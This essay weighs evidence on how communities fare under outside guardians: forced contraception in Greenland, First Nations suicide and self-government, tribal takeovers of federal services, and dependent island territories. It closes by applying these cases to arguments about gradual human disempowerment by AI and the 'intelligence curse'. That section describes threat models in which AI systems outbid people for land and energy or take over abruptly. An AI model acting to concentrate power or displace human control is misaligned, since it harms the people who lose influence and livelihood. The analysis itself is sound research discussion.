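Better health care made Greenland's population grow quickly, and Danish planners came to see the growth as a problem. From 1966 the health authorities fitted women and girls with intrauterine devices (IUDs) to lower the birth rate. An official inquiry in 2025 found that at least 4,000 had received one by 1970, about half of those of childbearing age, according to the BBC's *Greenland contraception scandal victims hear Danish PM's emotional apology* (2025).

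Nobody knows how many of the Greenlandic women and girls fitted with IUDs agreed to it. The inquiry examined more than 300 cases in which women, and girls as young as 12, had not known about the device or had not consented. PBS's *Hundreds of Greenlandic women and girls were forcibly given contraception* reports that the inquiry documented 488 occasions of forced contraception between 1960 and 1991, including hormone injections. Some women suffered heavy bleeding or serious infections, and some could never have children. Aviaq Petersen was 24 when a gynaecologist told her that she had an IUD. She believes a doctor inserted it during an abortion ten years earlier.

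The authorities saw smaller families as a way to improve living standards, health and social conditions, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd (2026). They may have been right that many women wanted fewer children. But then they could have offered contraception and let each woman decide, which would have met much of the same goal without injuring women who would have refused. The planners' good intentions did not protect these women, because nobody was required to ask for their consent. Home rule in 1979 did not protect them either, because the Danish government still ran the clinics.

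Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised publicly in August 2025 and again in Nuuk that September. Greenland's prime minister told the women, "You were not asked." Denmark has since approved payments of 300,000 kroner (about $46,500) to each victim. Baker (2026), in *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland*, quotes one of Greenland's two members of the Danish parliament, who complained that some women had died while waiting. The other, Naaja Nathanielsen, thinks the trauma of the contraception campaign is one reason many women in Greenland today have abortions instead of using contraception.

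In August 2026 the Greenlandic government released two expert reports on whether the contraception campaign had been a genocide. Both found that giving women contraception without valid consent had violated their rights. News accounts disagree about whether both reports rejected the charge of genocide. The Cyprus Mail's *Forced birth control in Greenland violated women's rights but didn't constitute genocide* (2026) says they did, while the Associated Press' *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Greenlandic women and girls constituted genocide* (2026) says they were divided.

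### First Nations in British Columbia

Greenland is a single case, so it is hard to know what would have happened there under different rulers. British Columbia has nearly 200 First Nations communities, known as bands, and some have taken back much more control from the Canadian authorities than others. The psychologists Chandler and Lalonde compared youth suicide across 196 of these bands in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998).

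Chandler and Lalonde began with the theory that adolescents change so quickly that some lose the sense of being the same person over time, and then no longer see the future as their own. In earlier interviews, more than four fifths of actively suicidal teenagers could not explain what made them the same person as before, although other teenagers in psychiatric hospitals could. Chandler and Lalonde reasoned that young people would be at especially high risk of suicide in a community cut off from its own past and future. They chose six signs that a band was rebuilding this continuity, mainly because records existed for every band.

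The table shows annual suicides per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24, in bands with and without each marker, over five years between 1987 and 1992.

| Marker | Share of Native youth in bands with it | Rate with it | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 12% | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early claims to traditional land | 64% | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 22% | 71.1 | 116.2 |
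| Some control of health services | 46% | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | 62% | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 62% | 99.0 | 123.7 |

Bands with more of the six markers tended to have lower youth suicide rates. The rate was 137.5 for bands with none, and bands with all six had no youth suicides.

Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, repeated the study with data from 1993 to 2000. They added two markers, bringing the total to eight: control of child and family services, and a band council with a majority of women. Each marker was associated with lower suicide rates, and there were again no youth suicides in communities with all eight. Suicide had a correlation of only 0.11 with an index of bands' economic and social conditions, which could easily be due to chance. But nearly all the bands were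 poor, so the study cannot show how much difference real prosperity would make.

### How much the British Columbian results can bear

Some of the best-known figures from this research are weaker evidence than they appear. Chandler and Lalonde emphasise that 111 of the 196 bands, or 57%, had no youth suicides in the first period, which they take as evidence that these bands were doing something right. But an average band had only about 90 young people. At the overall suicide rate for Native youth, a band of that size would have had a 61% chance of going five years without a suicide, so luck alone could produce about as many suicide-free bands as the researchers found.

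The highest rate for any band was 3,636 per 100,000, which two deaths in five years would produce in a band with eleven young people. The later chapter also states that over 90% of the suicides in the first period occurred in fewer than 10% of the bands. This contradicts the original figures, in which 97 young people died and 85 bands lost at least one.

The comparison for self-government is more reliable because it pools many bands. The 18.2 in the table represents only two deaths. If self-governing bands had faced the same risk as the others, they would have had about 13 on average, and the odds of seeing two or fewer by chance are roughly 1 in 6,000. The real odds are less extreme because one suicide can lead to others nearby, so deaths tend to cluster, but chance is still not the most likely explanation. Chandler and Lalonde add that communities with low or high rates in one period generally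 had similar rates in the other.

Reverse causation is a more serious problem. A band has to organise, raise money and negotiate for years to win self-government, and a community in the middle of a suicide crisis may not manage it. Governments may also prefer to hand control of services to bands that already seem to be coping. Chandler and Lalonde accept that an unknown third factor could explain both local control and low suicide rates.

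Chandler told Canadian members of parliament that suicide was highest in communities that had sought self-government but got stuck, often after borrowing heavily to pay for legal help (House of Commons Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs, *Evidence*, 2016). His account suggests that an energetic community is not enough to protect young people, since these communities fared worse than the ones that never tried. Disappointment and debt may have done harm of their own, much as some retirement-home residents declined after losing visits they had controlled. But Chandler gave no figures, and the bids may have stalled because the communities were already in trouble.

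Control is also hard to separate from culture. Every self-governing band also had other markers from the original list, and all but two had all five. The measures were rough too. A band's control of police and fire services, for example, was judged largely by whether it owned its firefighting equipment. In a related study, *Aboriginal Language Knowledge and Youth Suicide* (2007), Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde found that youth suicide was close to zero in the few bands where at least half the members could hold a conversation in their own language. A guardian could in principle protect a language without giving its speakers any power, although the Canadian government had spent generations trying to eliminate Indigenous languages.

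The pattern may not hold elsewhere. Canadian Inuit have kept their languages and gained some self-government, yet their suicide rates are high. One committee member pointed out that the Cree and Inuit of northern Quebec live under the same agreement, with similar powers over schools and health, but have very different suicide rates. Lalonde wanted to follow the British Columbian bands for longer, but told the committee that researchers could no longer easily get figures for individual communities.

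### American tribes that took over federal services

For much of the twentieth century, federal officials ran the clinics, schools and land offices on American reservations. The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 allowed tribes to take over such services and receive the money the government would otherwise have spent on them. In principle, this changes who runs the services without changing what is provided, but the government often failed to cover tribes' administrative costs until the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that it had to pay them in full.

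The sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt have studied the results since the 1980s. In *Sovereignty and Nation-Building* (1998), they report finding no case of lasting economic success on a reservation where outsiders made the major decisions. Their explanation, similar to Mill's, is that a federal official who approves a bad project keeps his job, while tribal leaders and voters have to live with the consequences.

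Cornell and Kalt think that tribes need, besides self-rule, stable rules, courts that politicians cannot control, and a form of government their own people regard as legitimate. *Where's the Glue?* (2000) compares the White Mountain Apache in Arizona with the Oglala Sioux of Pine Ridge in South Dakota. Both had constitutions based on a federal model from the 1930s, with a powerful elected leader. The model suited the Apache, who had a tradition of strong single leaders, and they built several successful businesses. The Sioux had traditionally divided authority among councils, and under the new system their politics was unstable and their economy stayed very weak.

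These case studies are useful for generating ideas but can't test them well. Researchers who already know which tribes prospered may easily see a good fit between culture and constitution in those tribes. Ambitious tribes may also be the most likely to demand control, which would help explain why successful tribes govern themselves.

Forestry provides a more careful test. In *Bureaucrats and Indians* (1994), Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves studied 75 tribes with substantial timber. Some relied on federal foresters, while others had taken over part or all of the work. As jobs moved from federal to tribal control, productivity rose and tribes got better prices for their timber, probably because federal foresters gained nothing personally from a good sale. But tribes could choose whether to take over, so those with the most to gain probably did so first.

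Health services have produced some impressive results, but the comparisons supporting them are weaker. An Alaska Native organisation, the Southcentral Foundation, took over primary care in Anchorage in the late 1990s and redesigned it around what patients said they wanted, such as same-day appointments with a familiar team. Its chief executive, Katherine Gottlieb, reports in *The Nuka System of Care* (2013) that emergency visits and hospital admissions both fell by about half. Driscoll and colleagues (2013), a team led from outside the organisation, found that emergency visits had been rising before the redesign and dropped during it. A hospital company could have introduced the same appointments without tribal control, but self-government may have made the choice to listen to patients more likely.

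One of the few results on suicide comes from the White Mountain Apache. In 2001 their tribal council began requiring people to report suicidal behaviour, and local Apache workers then visited those at risk. Cwik and colleagues (*American Journal of Public Health*, 2016) found that the annual suicide rate fell from 40.0 per 100,000 in 2001–2006 to 24.7 in 2007–2012, while the national rate stayed about the same or rose slightly. On a reservation of about 17,000 people, that means roughly 40 deaths in the first six years and 25 in the next six. Some of the fall could be chance or a return to normal after a bad period. Johns Hopkins University helped to run the programme, so the result is also evidence that outside expertise can help when the people concerned are in charge.

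### What critics of tribal self-rule have found

Incomes on reservations have risen since tribes gained more control, but not steadily. During the 1990s, income per person grew by about 36% on reservations with casinos and 21% on those without, compared with 11% in the United States as a whole, according to a 2005 databook by Jonathan Taylor and Kalt. Gambling money can't directly explain the gains on reservations without casinos. But reservation incomes had fallen during the 1980s, when self-determination was already law and the federal government was cutting its spending on tribes, so self-rule evidently did not make up for the lost money.

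Some economists argue that tribal control can itself keep people poor. Since 1953, state courts have handled many disputes on some reservations, while tribal courts have handled them on others. Terry Anderson and Dominic Parker, in *Sovereignty, Credible Commitments, and Economic Prosperity on American Indian Reservations* (2008), found that incomes grew considerably faster between 1969 and 1999 where state courts had jurisdiction. They think outside lenders and companies were more willing to do business under courts they trusted. A later study by Valentina Dimitrova-Grajzl and colleagues (2014) concluded instead that state jurisdiction raised crime and lowered incomes. The economic effect of tribal courts is therefore uncertain, but a self-governing community may still have to weigh whether outsiders will trust its courts.

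Self-government can also work badly when outsiders have forced separate communities to share a government. In *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (2014), Christian Dippel studied reservations where the US government had combined bands that used to govern themselves separately. These reservations are about 30% poorer today than others, even when he compares reservations belonging to the same tribe. Much of the gap seems to have opened only after tribal governments gained more power, which gave the bands something to fight over.

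A tribe's freedom does not protect each of its members either. Dozens of tribes have expelled people from their rolls, sometimes after casinos made membership valuable, and federal courts usually decline to intervene. People who are expelled can lose their vote, payments and housing, somewhat like the Kuwaitis who lost their citizenship. But a tribe can also share casino money widely, as the Eastern Cherokee dividend shows.

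### Which comparison best isolates a collective say

Greenland has the longest record and by far the largest change in suicide, but it is the hardest case to interpret. Housing, work, alcohol, family life and government all changed within a few decades, and there is no matching case that modernised under its own leaders. Comparing Greenland's regions helps to separate the effects of modernisation from those of home rule, but it can't show what would have happened if Greenlanders had gained more say over these changes, or gained it earlier.

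The British Columbian studies are better because they compare many communities in one province over the same years and measure deaths rather than money. Their weakness is that the bands that gained self-government had worked for it and already had most of the other markers. The large difference in suicide rates makes it reasonable to think that control helps, but it doesn't justify an estimate of how much.

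The American takeovers come closest to isolating the effect of a collective say. When a tribe replaces federal foresters with its own, the forest, the buyers and much of the funding stay the same, and the main change is in who decides. Because tribes took over at different times, each tribe's results can be compared with its own past and with those of tribes still under federal management. Krepps and Caves used these comparisons to study timber, but a higher price for logs does not show that people's lives improved. Nobody seems to have used them to study suicide or life evaluation across many tribes, although tribes now run more than half of the federal health programme for American Indians and the takeover dates are on record.

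## Small islands that stayed under a richer state

*A global comparison of non-sovereign island territories* (Ferdinand, Oostindie and Veenendaal, 2020) counts 40 former colonies, including Greenland, that still belong to a richer state. Nearly all are small islands, and together they have about seven million people, almost half of them in Puerto Rico. These territories are the best evidence that people can do well without full sovereignty and choose to remain without it. On average they are richer and healthier than small independent islands, and no small island nation has become independent since Palau in 1994.

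### Income and health

In *The advantages of political affiliation*, McElroy and Pearce compared 25 dependent islands with 30 independent ones, nearly all with fewer than a million people. Most of their figures come from a 2005 reference book.

| Average | Dependent islands | Independent islands |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $17,416 | $8,463 |
| Life expectancy | 76.8 years | 70.0 years |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 11.5 | 24.0 |
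| Adult literacy | 94.9% | 90.5% |
| Unemployment | 11.6% | 15.0% |
| Net migration per 1,000 people | 1.9 arriving | 3.8 leaving |

The differences in literacy and unemployment could be due to chance, but the others are probably too large for that. In 2012 McElroy repeated the comparison with a new co-author, Parry, again covering 25 dependent and 30 independent islands but using 22 indicators for every fifth year from 1990 to 2010. People on the dependent islands were richer and healthier and lived longer throughout, so the earlier result did not depend on the year chosen.

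The income gap probably overstates how much better off ordinary islanders are, because the dependent group includes tax havens such as the Cayman Islands, where some of the GDP belongs to foreign companies and investors. The two studies also didn't measure life evaluation, so they can't show whether people on dependent islands are more satisfied with their lives.

### Votes on independence

Islanders offered independence have usually turned it down, but they still wanted a say in how they were governed. When Puerto Ricans voted on alternatives to their current status in 2012, 61.2% of those who answered chose US statehood and only 5.5% chose independence, though many left the question blank. People living in Puerto Rico can't vote for president and have only a non-voting member in Congress. Statehood would give them a presidential vote and voting members of Congress, so most of those who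 answered were asking for more influence over the country that governs them. Ferdinand and colleagues report that the US government did nothing in response.

New Caledonia has the strongest independence movement in the French territories. About 57% of voters chose to stay with France in 2018 and 53% in 2020, and most supporters of independence boycotted a third vote in 2021. Deadly riots broke out in 2024 over a French plan to let more recent settlers vote in local elections. French Polynesia's leaders also proposed a route to independence at the United Nations in October 2026, according to Asia Pacific Report's *French Polynesia proposes ‘pathway to independence’ process at UN* (2026).

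Sometimes the richer state has made leaving costly. The Faroe Islands narrowly voted for independence in 1946, but Denmark did not accept the result. The islands planned another vote for 2001 but cancelled it after Denmark threatened to stop its financial support. People who depend on a richer state's money can't vote entirely freely on whether to leave it.

### Tokelau's two referendums

Tokelau consists of three coral atolls about 500 km north of Samoa, with around 1,500 people and no airport. New Zealand has run it since the 1920s. Connell writes in *'We are not ready'* that, from the 1970s onwards, islanders told visiting UN missions they weren't ready to manage their own affairs. They wanted better local conditions first. New Zealand was keener on self-government than they were, and in the 1990s it gave Tokelau's assembly, the General Fono, the power to run the administration and pass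 laws.

In 2006 and 2007 Tokelauans voted on whether to govern themselves in free association with New Zealand. The Cook Islands and Niue already had this status. Their islanders run their own affairs and keep New Zealand citizenship, and either side can end the arrangement. Full independence was not on the ballot, although McElroy and Pearce describe the 2006 vote as a refusal of it.

Most voters said yes to self-government both times. Scoop's *Tokelau Votes To Retain Status Quo* gives the 2006 result as 349 votes to 232, or 60% in favour. In 2007, 446 of 692 valid votes, about 64%, were in favour, according to UN News' *Tokelau narrowly rejects self-government option in UN-supervised ballot*. Both votes failed because the General Fono required a two-thirds majority for a change of status. The second would have passed if 16 no voters had voted yes. Tokelau is therefore weak evidence that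 people prefer to let a guardian govern them. Since Tokelauans set the high threshold themselves, the results more likely reflect caution about a change they might not be able to reverse.

New Zealand Herald's *Tokelau votes to stay with NZ* reports that many islanders feared they lacked the skills to run a nation and did not trust New Zealand's promises to keep paying, even though a treaty would have included the funding. Some who voted no seem to have thought that New Zealand would feel more responsible for a territory it governed than for one it had let go. If so, they accepted less control partly to secure that funding.

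Tokelau's self-determination is still an open question. The General Fono decided in 2022 to revive talks on it before the centenary of New Zealand's administration, according to a United Nations (2025) draft resolution. PMN's *Committee to decide on Tokelau referendum* reports that a special committee would consult the villages on whether to vote again in 2026.

### Whether dependence made the islands rich

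A richer state can help an island through aid, trade and tourism, and by letting islanders migrate and send money home. The economist Geoff Bertram long argued that these ties explained why dependent islands were richer. In 1999 he found that independent small islands in the Pacific had about a fifth of the income of dependent ones, and in 2010 he wrote that sovereignty taken too far was a burden on living standards. In *Sovereignty, non-sovereignty, and economic development in small island economies* (2026), Bertram explains why the evidence later ruled out this view.

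His earlier view that independence made islands poor left it unclear why so many had accepted it. They may have cared more about freedom and national pride than about money, been unable to foresee the financial cost, or had little choice. A simpler possibility was that independence had not made them poor.

A 2005 study by Sampson found that dependent and independent islands grew at the same rate between 1995 and 2003, and McElroy and Parry's figures show the same pattern from 1985. If political status had caused the income gap, the two groups should have had similar incomes when decolonisation began after 1945, and the dependent islands should then have grown faster. With equal growth, an island that starts out 2.5 times as rich as another will still be 2.5 times as rich forty years later, whatever its political status.

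Many islands became independent only in the 1970s, and it is hardly plausible that a 2.5-fold income gap opened between 1970 and 1985. The dependent islands would have had to grow about 6 percentage points faster every year. Later data confirmed that the gap already existed in 1960, when most of the now-independent islands were still colonies. The islands that stayed dependent were then between 2 and 3.5 times as rich. Of the nine Caribbean territories with above-average incomes that year, only the Bahamas later became independent.

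Income figures for most islands don't go back much further, so Bertram used imports per person instead. Small islands buy more from abroad as they get richer, so imports follow income closely. His longest series covers 38 islands from 1900 to 2021. Weighted by population, the islands that would stay dependent imported slightly less per person than the others in 1900, but about twice as much from the 1930s. The ratio held steady from the 1950s to the 1980s, while most of the others became independent.

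If each island counts equally, the islands that would stay dependent were already ahead in 1900, partly because a few, such as Bermuda and Hawaii, were unusually rich. But their lead on this measure also jumped in the 1930s and changed little during decolonisation.

Richer colonies may therefore have been more likely to stay, which reverses the order of events Bertram first proposed. They may have had more bargaining power, or the colonial powers may have wanted to keep them. Britain gave up the Gilbert and Ellice Islands as soon as the phosphate on one of them ran out, while France kept New Caledonia, which had nickel. But Nauru had phosphate and won independence against Australia's wishes, and Tokelau had very little and stayed. Bertram concludes only that the data do not reject this explanation. To confirm it, historians would have to study how each island got its political status.

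His third explanation is that something else made certain islands both richer and more likely to stay. He suggests studying local elites in the 1920s and 1930s, since some had much more to gain than others from close ties with the colonial power. Another possible factor is the empire an island belonged to, because France absorbed its small islands while many British ones became independent.

Equal growth doesn't quite prove that political status has no effect. Poor economies sometimes catch up with rich ones, and independence might have stopped poorer islands from doing so. Bertram's long series also cover only income and imports, so access to a richer state's hospitals could still explain some of the gap in life expectancy. But there is no good evidence that dependence made these islands rich or held back their growth.

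### Local control and a way out

These islanders have far more power than most people who live under a guardian. Most elect their own governments, which handle at least some local affairs, while the richer state usually controls defence and foreign policy. The amount of local control may matter more than formal sovereignty. Bertram cites a study by Lucic and Hoarau which found that, among both dependent and independent islands, those with more autonomy tended to have better economic and social outcomes. Here too, it is uncertain whether autonomy caused the better outcomes, because a richer state may give more autonomy to islands that are already doing well.

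Many islanders can also leave. People born in the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau are New Zealand citizens, according to News Wire's *Luxon hosts the first Realm leaders meeting* (2026), and most people born in American territories are US citizens. A Puerto Rican lacks a full say because of where she lives, but she can move to Florida without anyone's permission and vote for president there. Her position is very different from that of a patient in a closed hospital or a Gulf citizen who would lose generous benefits by emigrating.

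The right to leave can partly replace sovereignty because it limits how badly the richer state's mistakes can hurt any one person. After Hurricane Maria devastated Puerto Rico in 2017, about 300,000 people left for the mainland. This idea also fits the view of Frey and colleagues that people who have alternatives care less about how others make decisions.

But leaving does little to protect a community, and the threat of leaving puts no pressure on a richer state that would be glad to see people go. In 1965 New Zealand began a resettlement scheme for Tokelauans, originally aiming to move everyone to save the cost of supporting the islands. In 1975 the islanders asked New Zealand to stop the scheme because they were losing too many people of working age. By 2006 six times as many Tokelauans lived in New Zealand as in Tokelau.

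Islanders are also protected because the richer state can't easily abandon them. Ferdinand and colleagues argue that no such state can now end the relationship on its own, because the United Nations accepts a freely chosen link with a former colonial power as a legitimate outcome of decolonisation. Islanders therefore depend less on goodwill than the subjects of an oil monarchy do, though generous support isn't guaranteed.

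### The search for "true equality"

Ferdinand and colleagues found serious independence movements in only two or three territories but deep dissatisfaction in nearly all of them. Islanders mostly want what the paper calls "true equality", meaning the same living standards and public services as people in the richer state, along with respect for their own culture. They are usually better off than their independent neighbours, but they resent being poorer than their fellow citizens overseas. Ferdinand and colleagues also attribute most of the islands' wealth to their political status. Bertram's evidence contradicts that claim, but the account of what islanders want doesn't depend on it.

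The Dutch Caribbean shows that more money can come with less self-government. In 2010 the three smallest islands became part of the Netherlands itself, much like overseas municipalities. The Dutch government then spent about €10,000 per person there each year, at least ten times as much as on the three larger islands, which govern themselves. Yet a 2015 survey of the small islands found that many people felt deprived and shut out of decisions, and some spoke of "recolonisation".

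Surveys across all six Dutch islands in 1998 and 2015 found that most people wanted to stay in the kingdom, even as resentment of the Dutch presence grew. They valued the money, the security and the passport. They also valued Dutch supervision of their own politicians, so some islanders evidently trust the Netherlands to restrain leaders they elected themselves. Resentment may have grown for other reasons, such as mass tourism, but more money did not prevent it.

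The richer state can take local control away. Norfolk Island, an Australian territory, governed itself from 1979. Its government got into debt and offered in 2010 to give up self-rule in return for financial help. In 2015 a large majority of islanders voted to keep self-rule, but Australia abolished it later that year. Britain removed the elected government of the Turks and Caicos Islands in 2009 over suspected corruption.

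Tokelau may have lost some control more recently. In February 2026 a group of Pacific states expelled it from a scheme for selling fishing rights to foreign boats. *Tokelau loses more than 60% of fishing revenue after PNA expulsion* (Tawanakoro, 2026) reports that this cost the islands most of their only independent income and left them more dependent on New Zealand. PINA's *New Zealand closes down Tokelau self-governance* (2026) blames New Zealand for wanting to take over management of Tokelau's waters. PINA's *Tokelau fisheries row* (2026) reports that New Zealand denies having taken more control. The states that expelled Tokelau have given no clear public reason.

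These cases suggest that many people will trade sovereignty for security if they can still run local affairs and leave when they want to. They are much less willing to give up local control. Norfolk Islanders, for example, voted to keep it despite their debts. The trade also costs the richer state very little relative to its budget. New Zealand has budgeted NZ$138 million for Tokelau over about three years, or roughly NZ$29,000 per islander a year. New Zealand might be much less generous if the islanders outnumbered its taxpayers.

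## Arguments about AI drawn from these precedents

Some AI researchers expect nearly everyone to end up as dependent on outside support as the people of Tokelau. In the future they describe, AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions, while people live on income from property or payments from the state. People might be richer than almost anyone today, but they would have little bargaining power because nobody would need their labour.

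People who worry about this future often conflate two claims that need different evidence. One is that provision would eventually stop, because whoever controlled the AI would have no reason to keep paying. The other is that people's lives would go badly even if provision continued. Equatorial Guinea's neglect of its people bears on the first claim, and the high life evaluations of Emiratis bear on the second.

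### Why societies have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system plotting against them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) places their scenario in a new class, distinct from the older picture of AI suddenly seizing power.

Economies and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas want the money she earns from doing work that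 somebody else wants.

States have needed people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of why governments built schools and extended political rights.

If AI could do all this work more cheaply, the deliberate methods would weaken as well. A strike achieves little when machines can replace the strikers, and automated security forces won't refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies and governments that held back would fall behind those that did not. Solving the problem in one area could also make it worse in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

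The incentives in this account are plausible, but it is hard to tell how strong they would be. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society that doesn't rely on human work. Their nearest example is rentier states, which still need many people to run them.

### Losing influence and losing a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs.

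Under relative disempowerment, crime and corruption might fall and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that few people could understand. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but the cultures are marginal within modern states.

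Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, or companies might stop making things that only people need. This could lead to human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if living standards never fell below today's, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. People in charge of a vastly larger economy could use it to cure diseases, explore space or restore forests, whereas people who were comfortable but had no influence would have to hope that the AI systems did something worthwhile.

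This is a claim about missed opportunities, so survey evidence that Emiratis are content could not refute it. The loss would be huge if most of the economy's resources went into calculations of no value to anyone, one possibility Kulveit and colleagues describe, but much smaller if AI systems used those resources well.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a more specific argument about why provision might stop. They call it the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that some economists think afflicts countries rich in oil or minerals, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains. It has five steps:

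1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling.
2. AI becomes able to do almost any job, and a few companies and states control it.
3. Governments come to live mainly on taxes from AI companies, much as oil states live on oil.
4. Schools, wages and welfare stop bringing a return, so governments and companies stop paying for them.
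5. People who earn nothing have no means to demand more, and at best they live on charity.

One objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but the government would have no economic reason to fund schools. This reply is more convincing for an autocracy than for a democracy, where parents can vote.

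Drago and Laine also think the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues look more like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, whereas corporate taxes supplied 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022. But the source of a government's money is a poor guide to how its people are doing, since Norwegians rate their lives more highly than Americans do, and people in Saudi Arabia rate theirs about the same as Americans.

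They see two real ways to escape the curse. A country can have strong democratic institutions before the money arrives, as Norway did, or it can build an economy that relies on many kinds of human work. AI would close off the second route if it could do that work better than people.

### Whether the Gulf's bargain could survive

Drago and Laine acknowledge that most Gulf monarchies provide generously, and they accept Eibl and Hertog's explanation that rulers built welfare states because they feared revolt. They give three reasons why people living under an autocracy with advanced AI should not count on similar generosity.

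One objection is that a welfare state would only hide the resource curse, because the ruler would still have an incentive to neglect people. This is true, but it affects people only if the welfare later disappears.

Another argument is that a ruler who gives in to a threat can always go back to repression. Oman is evidence against this, since its government kept providing for people for decades after defeating the rebels. Repression and welfare can also grow together, as they often did in the countries Eibl and Hertog studied.

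The last reason is the most serious. AI surveillance could detect nearly every threat to a ruler, and autonomous weapons could defeat any uprising. A ruler with no opponents to fear could safely cut welfare. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

Their argument gives too little weight to how cheap welfare might become. Suppose a ruler has a 2% chance of losing power, and spending on welfare would cut this to 0.5%. If welfare costs a fifth of his income, he keeps about 80% of his income on average by paying for it and 98% by not paying, so he provides none. If AI makes the economy so large that the same welfare costs only 1% of his income, he keeps 98.5% by paying for it, which is slightly more than he keeps by not paying.

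A completely selfish ruler who faced no threat would share nothing, however little it cost, but one who cared even slightly about his people or his reputation might well spend 1% of his wealth on them. AI could make rulers less afraid of their people and also make it cheaper to provide for them, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

### Rentier states that don't fit the argument

Some writers make the precedent look much worse than it is. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and states that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". It uses this claim to argue that governments should start taxing AI before they lose their incentive to look after people.

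The claim that most citizens are destitute is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. When Gallup surveyed Saudi citizens in 2010, they were as likely to be thriving as people in the typical rich country, and Oman has brought child deaths far below the regional average. Both countries do have some poor citizens and many poor migrants. The case for taxing AI doesn't depend on the claim, since a government could lose the will to provide for people even if most oil states have not.

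Drago and Laine's own example, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weaker. The country has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government can't spend minerals that are still in the ground, and the country has been through long wars. A state with a large AI industry would have far more income per person, so the Gulf monarchies and Equatorial Guinea are better comparisons.

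States funded by resource income differ greatly in how they treat their people, even when that income is about the same per person. They are good evidence that rulers who don't need their people's taxes can choose whether to provide for them, but not that such rulers usually choose to stop.

### The argument from being needed

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, put its central idea more bluntly in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because educated, free citizens made them richer and stronger in war. On this view, democracy owes more to competition between states than to moral progress, and states would have much less reason to keep it once machines could do the work and the fighting.

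History suggests that being needed offers only weak protection. China's government needed its peasants' labour and still let millions die in the famine of 1958–61, and slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved but still treated them brutally. Kulveit and colleagues compare powerless humans to "cattle in an industrial farm", but farmers need their cattle, and the cattle live badly anyway. An owner who needs someone's work has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to give them a good life.

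People can also live well when the economy doesn't need their work. Retired people usually do, and so do many Gulf citizens whose jobs exist mainly to distribute oil money. However, workers have their own reasons to support pensions because they expect to retire one day. This protection for retirees would weaken if hardly anyone worked.

Duvenaud thinks goods and services would first become much cheaper, and people might enjoy "luxury apartments" for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. Trouble would come later, when land or energy became scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then seem selfish, because the same resources could run millions of digital minds. If he is right, surveys taken during the comfortable years would show almost nothing about how safe people were, which is what the protection theory would predict.

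He expects political freedom to suffer sooner. Millions of people without jobs would have time to protest, and governments might restrict them to keep order. People sharing a fixed sum of money would also gain from silencing one another, since a larger share for one group would mean less for the rest. Kuwait may be a small example, because its mass withdrawals of citizenship also reduced the number of people entitled to state benefits, although saving money was not necessarily the motive.

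Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. This estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thinks the most likely outcome is that people lose some influence before AI systems take over more abruptly. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever.

### What happened to the aristocrats

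Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, objected in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper (2025) that people could lose power to AI systems and still benefit from trading with them. He compared this to the industrial revolution, when the aristocracy lost influence but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained.

Other writers draw the opposite lesson from the same aristocrats. Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), points out that the aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet still lost their dominance. Much of the growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, which newcomers often built with small loans. People who own today's land and shares might likewise own little of an AI economy. Duvenaud adds that, as far as he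 understands, English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

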